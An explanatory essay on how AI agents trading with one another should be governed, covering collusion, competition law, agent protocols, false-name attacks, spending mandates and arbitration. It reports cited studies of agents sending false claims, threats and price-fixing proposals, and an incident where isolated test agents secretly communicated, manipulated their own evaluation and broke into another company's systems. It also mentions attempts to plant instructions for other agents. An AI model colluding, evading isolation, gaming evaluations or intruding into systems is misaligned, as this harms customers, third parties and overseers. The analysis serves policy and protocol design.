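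Agents that can write to each other sometimes propose price-fixing outright. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending machines for a simulated year. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions did not mention collusion or honesty. About one email in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, with false claims by far the most common. In one email, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. In its private reasoning, the agent treated the email as a routine task, to do after placing an order with a supplier and before checking its bank balance.

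### What competition law covers

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a guide from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes four ways in which software can be involved in collusion:

1. Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two sellers of posters on Amazon had set their software not to undercut each other.
2. Competitors use the same pricing service, which passes confidential information between them or uses it to recommend prices.
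3. Each competitor's software reacts so predictably to the others that prices stay high without any contact.
4. AI systems that have instructions only to maximise profit learn to coordinate by themselves.

The first is plainly illegal, and the second can be too. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice settled a case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) describes the proposed terms, which require RealPage to stop using rivals' private data to recommend rents in real time. In March 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*.

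The last two situations are harder because the law generally requires an agreement, or at least some understanding, between competitors. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that keeping prices high without communicating is generally lawful. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice promised in May 2026 to treat the knowing use of an algorithm like a simple agreement that does the same thing. That covers companies that know what their software is doing, but it wouldn't clearly cover the sellers in Lee's experiment, whose agents could not communicate and had no instructions to coordinate.

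The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning the strategies that sustain collusion, such as rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, rather than high prices themselves. But a test for punishment can miss some cases, since *Learning to Charge More* shows that learning algorithms can get stuck at high prices without punishing anyone. Similarly, once prices had settled among Lee's agents, Claude and Gemini lowered theirs after only about one in five new undercuts. The CMA can also investigate a whole market, and may be able to impose remedies without proving that anyone reached an understanding.

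The CMA also suggests that companies write explicit rules against collusion into their agents' prompts, though this may not be enough. In *Institutional AI* (2026), as Lee summarises it, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion between pairs of language-model agents, but outside enforcement did.

Competitors may also end up with agents from the same supplier. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. Lee's results suggest that sharing a model can be enough to keep prices high, even when competitors don't share confidential data.

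### Competition as the default

Competition is an attractive default because it requires little of the participants. Sellers don't have to agree on what is fair or reveal what a job costs them, and buyers who get a bad offer can go elsewhere. No central planner has to know which agent is good at what. The results of Trivedi and colleagues suggest that even a simple auction wastes little when several agents are close in ability.

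The main objection is that market prices reflect only the interests of the people who trade. The neighbours in the pollution example don't buy or sell anything, so the price doesn't reflect the harm to them. Competition can also be wasteful in itself, as in contests where the losers' effort produces nothing.

Better agents won't necessarily fix a badly designed market. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) gives the example of a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Sensible buyers will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers leave, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. The market collapses because the buyers reason correctly, and smarter buyers could make it collapse sooner.

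### Cooperation as the default

Agents should cooperate at least when they can share something without loss. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, o3 and GPT-5-mini began to talk as if they were trading, although they lost nothing by sharing and the game had no market. Fisheries also show how much agents can lose when each pursues its own gain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest organising agents into "mission economies", which would direct large amounts of computing power towards goals that a society has chosen.

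However, agents that cooperate readily may do so with the wrong partners or for the wrong purpose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks, and achieved things they probably could not have done alone. They also worked together to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

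Cooperation can also worsen a group's judgement. Törnberg points out that when many agents share a model and its errors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. This is another reason for agents to write down their answers before seeing anyone else's.

An agent may also give away too much. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents needed energy to keep running and could donate it to others. Agents with a competitive goal hardly ever donated, while some with a cooperative goal donated so much that they shut down. That might be acceptable if one company owns all the agents, but an agent that gives everything to competitors serves its principal badly.

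### Different rules for different matters

The same companies can cooperate on some matters and compete on others. When Li and colleagues classified the vending-machine emails, they treated joint orders to meet a supplier's minimum as neutral and joint retail prices as collusion. They never objected to an agent changing its own prices independently. US authorities took a similar approach in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, described in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They said that properly designed sharing of technical information about attacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and distinguished this from sharing prices, output, costs, customers or business plans.

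This approach has the strongest case because it can keep the benefits of shared warnings without giving up competition on price. Its weakness is that some matters involve both cooperation and competition. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral objects that AI companies cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models reach the market.

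The dispute became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow down could legally count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

This closely resembles the case of the polluting sellers. If faster development puts the public at risk, some of the harm falls on people other than the companies and their customers, and each company may be unwilling to slow down alone. Slowing down could be better for everyone, but the companies would still have a reason to choose the pace that suits them best. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging".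 Other current and former US officials argue that existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. They are probably right about sharing test results and warnings. An agreement on pace is different because it limits what customers can buy, so someone who answers to the public should set the limit.

### Questions for a designer

Five questions cover most of what a designer needs to find out:

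1. Who outside the agreement gains or loses from what the agents do?
2. When those people count too, does cooperation raise the total, or does it only move money to the agents?
3. If some restraint is needed, could a charge or a limit achieve it while the agents go on competing?
4. What would the agents have to tell each other, and could they use it to coordinate prices, output or customers?
5. Who decides how far the cooperation goes, and can the people who bear the cost object?

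Suppose a second workshop opens across town with its own milling machine, and both workshops let agents set their hourly rates. One agent proposes that neither should charge less than $80. The furniture maker, the sign maker and other customers are outside this agreement, and they would pay higher rates and get fewer hours. The agents should compete, because limiting the milling wouldn't protect anyone else.

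The protocol can help by limiting which prices the workshops' agents see. If both workshops post their rates on a live list, their agents can watch each other and keep rates high without communicating, as many of the sellers did in Lee's experiment. Customers' agents could instead ask both workshops for a sealed quote on each job. Customers could still compare prices, but the workshops' agents would no longer have a full record of each other's prices. This is only a partial solution, because a workshop could pose as a customer to get quotes from its competitor.

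Now suppose a software update makes both machines overheat, and a fire could spread to the flats next door. Temperature readings would help both workshops find the fault. They are easy to share and reveal little about rates or orders, as long as the agents leave out when each machine was busy and for whom. The agents should cooperate here, and the protocol could give them a fixed form for fault reports with no space for other information.

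The agents might then go further and agree to run each machine for only 20 hours a week until the manufacturer fixes the fault. They would have good reason to agree, since a workshop that cut its hours alone would lose customers to the other. But fewer hours also mean higher rates, so the workshops might be slow to return to normal hours. A fire inspector could instead set the weekly limit and lift it once the repaired software passes a test. Until then, each workshop would still set its own rates for its remaining hours.

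## Running a protocol among agents with different owners

The workshop cannot make its rules binding just by announcing that it divides hours by the Nash solution and fines any company that leaves the machine dirty. The workshop first has to know which company each agent acts for, what that company has authorised, and which terms both sides accepted. It also needs a way to collect fines and someone to settle disputes over them.

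*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides such requirements into two layers. In the agreement layer, organisations sign contracts that set out their obligations, their liability and how they will resolve disputes. The infrastructure layer carries the agents' messages and can include shared systems for identity, reputation and monitoring. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no agreement layer.

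### What current standards supply

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise how an agent uses tools and data, such as a calendar. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which standardises how one agent hands work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A defines four things:

- an agent card, which describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it;
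- a task, with a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed";
- messages;
- artifacts, which are the results of a task.

The furniture maker's agent could use A2A to find the workshop's agent, ask for Thursday and receive a reply. But none of A2A's nine task states means "this offer stands until 5 p.m." or "both sides are now bound", so Albayaydh and Zhao had to add their negotiation rules on top of the protocol.

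Other standards cover payment and legal terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) proves that a user authorised a purchase. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent links the user's identity, the user's instructions and the agent's actions in one tamper-resistant record, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*.

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), launched in June 2026, records which terms applied to a deal. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works. A seller publishes its terms where agents can find them. Software turns the text into a fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the text, and records it with the payment. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its own copy of the terms and compare it with the recorded one.

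| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | Access to tools and data | How agents deal with each other |
| **A2A** | Finding an agent, delegating a task and following its progress | Which messages are binding |
| **AP2** | Proof that a user authorised a purchase | How the parties agree on a price and settle disputes |
| **Verifiable Intent** | A shared record of what a user authorised | Whether the purchase was a good one |
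| **LCP** | Proof of which terms applied | What the terms should be and whether a court will enforce them |

The five standards don't make an exchange fair or efficient. An agent could comply with all of them and still demand $990 of a $1,000 gain.

### One owner posing as many agents

Suppose four companies take turns on the milling machine, so that each gets a quarter of the slots. If one registers three agents under different names, the rotation has six members, and that company gets half the slots while the others get a sixth each. False names can also give a company extra votes, extra starting tokens in a karma system, or a larger Shapley value.

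In a Sybil attack, one owner poses as several participants. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that one principal can create any number of digital identities at negligible cost. Some systems check that each account belongs to a different person, but that doesn't help when the legitimate participants are software. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. Signed agent cards make it harder to impersonate someone else's agent, but one owner can still sign several cards.

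### False-name-proof rules

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under more than one name. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, show how hard this is. If two companies vote for one timetable and a third wants another, the third can invent two more voters and win three votes to two. Under the best false-name-proof rule for two options, an option is adopted if every vote is for it, and otherwise the outcome is decided by a coin toss. One company opposing 100 others would still win half the time.

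Auctions for several items have a similar weakness. Suppose the workshop sells Thursday morning and Thursday afternoon together. One company bids $100 for both slots. A second values the pair at $80 and a single slot at nothing. The auction accepts the bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the lowest amount it could have bid and still won. This extends the second-price rule to several items and makes honest bidding the best policy, as long as each company uses one name. The second company would lose with an honest bid of $80 for the pair, but it can bid $80 for the morning under one name and $80 for the afternoon under another. Those bids win because they total $160. Either bid alone could have been as low as $20 and still won, so the second company pays $40 in total for slots that the first company values more.

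Conitzer and Yokoo report a proof that no auction of this kind can be both false-name-proof and always efficient. The simplest safe rule sells all the slots as one package to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, which is wasteful when two companies want different slots. A better version gives the winner only the slots it wants and offers the rest to the next bidder. The price of each bundle is the highest rival bid that includes any of its slots. A buyer that splits its bid then pays two prices instead of one, which raises its total from $70 to $120 in one of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples.

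The workshop can do better if registering a false name costs money. Suppose two options start with equal chances of winning, and each vote by which one leads adds one percentage point to its chance, so a 50-vote lead makes victory certain. If winning is worth $1,000 to a company, an extra vote is worth at most $10, and a registration fee above $10 removes the reason to invent voters. Under majority rule, a vote that breaks a tie would be worth $500. The drawback is that the less popular option sometimes wins when the vote is close.

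Another solution is to check identities after the vote. If 60 names vote for one option and 40 for the other, the workshop needs to verify only 41 of the 60. The winning side then has more confirmed supporters than the losing side has votes. (If some names don't respond, the workshop removes them and counts again.)

The milling machine has few users, and they don't need to be anonymous, so the workshop should verify every company and give turns to companies instead of agents. It should also ask who owns each company, because one owner can set up several.

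Agents with different owners may still rely on the same evidence. If three companies' agents report that the machine is overheating, they may all have read the same faulty sensor. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that independent observations can produce identical reports, and a single observation can produce very different ones. The workshop therefore has to ask where each agent got its information.

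### Mandates and spending limits

An agent may agree to something its principal never authorised because it misread its instructions or another agent misled it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. Its main safeguard is the mandate, a signed record of what the agent may do. Suppose the furniture maker wants its agent to book milling time without asking each time:

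1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with constraints, such as "milling time only, this week, at most $400".
2. The furniture maker approves it on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The workshop sends a signed order, for example four hours on Thursday for $360.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for this order and sends it together with the open one.
5. The workshop checks the order against the constraints, and the payment provider checks the payment. Ordinary code does both checks and rejects anything outside the limits.

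PayPal lists budgets, product categories and timing among the conditions that users can set. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. After presenting one, the agent may not present another until it receives a rejection, so that it can't approve several orders with the same authority. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover an agent that passes part of its authority to another agent, as the winner of a Contract Net task might want to do.

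A spending limit does little to prevent a bad bargain. If the workshop sells the same hours to others for $300, an agent with a $400 limit can still pay $400 and pass every check. Disclosing the limit can also weaken the agent's bargaining position. AP2 requires agents to reveal only the constraints that a particular check needs, but a seller that has to check the budget could remember it and charge more next time. Leaving that check to the payment provider is safer because the provider doesn't set the price.

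Mandates also help establish who is responsible. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that, under a widely adopted American law on electronic transactions, software can form contracts for its users but can't be liable itself. If the furniture maker denies authorising a booking, the signed mandate is evidence of what it approved.

### Escrow, deposits and arbitration

Suppose the furniture maker pays $400 for Thursday's hours, but the workshop gives them to someone else. The furniture maker misses a delivery and loses another $1,000.

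With escrow, a third party holds the $400 until the furniture maker has used the machine. This protects the payment but doesn't cover the lost delivery. If the workshop had also put down a $1,000 deposit, which it would forfeit by breaking the booking, the furniture maker could recover the whole loss. However, deposits tie up money, and twenty such bookings would require $20,000 in deposits.

Both methods depend on someone noticing the breach. If the workshop notices only 60% of the time, the fine of 1.5 in the cleaning game costs a cheat 0.9 on average, less than the 1 it gains by not cleaning. The condition for a fine to work is

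fine × chance of detection > gain from cheating,

so a fine of 1.5 requires a detection rate above two-thirds.

If the companies disagree about what happened or what they agreed to, someone has to settle the dispute. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, proposes a procedure for disputes over agents' deals. It covers only business transactions in the United States. Agents can report a problem, but only their principals can file a claim. The payment stays in escrow until the case ends. For a $400 job, the claimant pays a $40 fee, and a panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to decide. Jobs worth more than $1,000 go to human arbitrators.

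The claimant gets the fee back if it wins and forfeits at most the fee if it loses. If the fee is the only cost, a claim is worth filing whenever the chance of winning is above about 9%, so the fee will deter only very weak claims. The $1 minimum fee is a bigger obstacle for tiny purchases. A claim on a $2 purchase is worth filing only if the chance of winning is above a third.

Arbitration can settle questions that a simple escrow program can't, such as whether a repair was good enough, but agents can complete many more deals before anyone decides the first case. Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods for high-value commitments and a principal's approval before irreversible ones. Escrow alone is probably enough when neither side can lose more than the price. A deposit is better when a breach is easy to see but causes losses beyond the price, and arbitration is worthwhile when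 the dispute requires judgement.

### When the rule is right and the inputs are wrong

Stone's draft criticises earlier designs for treating proof that an agent acted as proof that it did what its principal wanted. A log may prove that the workshop's machine cut 50 panels at 9 a.m., but not that they fit the customer's cabinets. According to the draft, about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, are about an unclear specification rather than whether the work was done.

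The draft's solution is for the order to include tests that software can run on delivery, such as a maximum error in each panel's width. In its example settings, the seller gets the money if the buyer doesn't object within 72 hours. This is convenient for routine jobs but unfair to a buyer whose panels warp after a week.

Agents can also use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" may mean different things to each side. The furniture maker might use it for the time the panels must arrive, while the workshop uses it for the time they leave the machine. Both agents could follow the protocol exactly and the panels would still be late, so the agreement should define such terms.

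False reports are harder to fix. If a company gets extra hours by falsely claiming that it could rent another machine cheaply, an audit of the calculation will find no error, because the result is correct for the numbers the company reported.

The workshop can ask for evidence from someone with no stake in the result, such as a written quote from the other machine's owner. It can also check a random sample of claims. Suppose a false claim gains 20 hours, and a company that the workshop catches loses those hours and pays a penalty. If a is the chance of a check, lying doesn't pay when

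a × penalty > (1 − a) × 20.

If the workshop checks half of all claims, a penalty worth more than 20 hours is enough. If it checks one claim in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 180 hours, nearly two months of the machine's time. Frequent checks with moderate penalties are more realistic, and they do less harm when the workshop wrongly accuses an honest company.

### Anthropic's negotiating norms

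Companies that develop agents are starting to write rules for negotiation in general, whereas the workshop writes them for its own machine. In October 2026, the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to two people familiar with its thinking, the company wants to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting fair outcomes.

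NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* summarises questions Anthropic is considering, including how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how it should judge other agents' reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious. One idea is to give agents a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and goals, along with the rules the agent must follow. Unlike an AP2 mandate, which limits what an agent can buy, this document could also govern how it bargains. Anthropic declined to comment, so these may only be early ideas.

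Realtid adds that Anthropic's research compares agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. That test could be hard to pass, since agents often misjudged their principals' tastes in the book-trading experiment.

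### Company norms, open standards and public regulation

The case for company norms is mainly practical. Developers know how their agents fail and can change the behaviour of all of them at once. People are already using agents to buy and sell, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for such agents did not exist.

But a developer's norms bind only its own agents. If those agents disclose defects and a competitor's agents don't, the developer's users may get worse deals and switch. The developer's commercial interests may also influence which norms it chooses. In Anthropic's office market, stronger models got better prices, and a company that sells access to stronger models has little reason to adopt norms that reduce that advantage. A norm about trust could also benefit the developer. If its agents are wary of everyone except one another, users have a reason to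 choose the agent that most other people already have.

Open standards can bind agents from many developers, and anyone can read and implement them. Competitors have reason to cooperate on them, since agents that can't communicate are less useful to everyone. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on agent protocols. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on authentication. The alliance will also develop Verifiable Intent.

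Companies that write an open protocol can still favour themselves. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's group on agent payments, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on authentication. These companies have the necessary expertise, but card networks have little reason to make it easier for agents to pay without cards.

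The legal standards raise similar concerns. The American Arbitration Association, which helps run LCP, earns income from arbitration. However, LCP lets the parties choose how to resolve disputes, and its founders plan to make it possible to transfer control to a neutral foundation. Stone's draft relies on a list of arbitrators that Stone's company selects.

Standards can also favour whoever writes the terms they carry. A draft on the Legal Context Protocol website describes four levels of trust. At the lowest, an agent that finds a seller's terms and goes ahead with the purchase implicitly accepts them. This favours sellers with good lawyers, since a buyer could be treated as having accepted a refund clause that its agent overlooked.

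Public regulation has the strongest claim to represent people who don't help write standards, such as tenants, job applicants and the neighbours of a polluting factory. It can also impose duties that no company would accept alone, such as limits on the use of a shared resource.

However, laws take time to pass and may prescribe methods that soon become obsolete. They can also favour the companies that help draft them. For example, a large developer might welcome a certification test that costs $500,000, because that is 50 cents per user for a developer with a million users but $500 per user for one with a thousand. Governments may also write requirements that suit their own country's companies.

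The most sensible arrangement is probably to divide the rules among the law, open standards and developers, according to what each does best. The law should settle who is liable for an agent's actions, what loyalty it owes its principal and what it must not do to the other side. Open standards are better suited to the formats of messages, signatures and records, since everyone benefits from using the same ones. Developers can decide matters such as tone and how often to consult the user, as long as they publish their choices and users can change them.

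The workshop has a conflict of interest too. It earns money from every forfeited deposit, so it might define late cancellation very strictly. The furniture maker and the sign maker should ask for advance notice of rule changes and an outside arbitrator for disputes with the workshop. They could also insist that forfeited deposits go to whichever company lost its slot.
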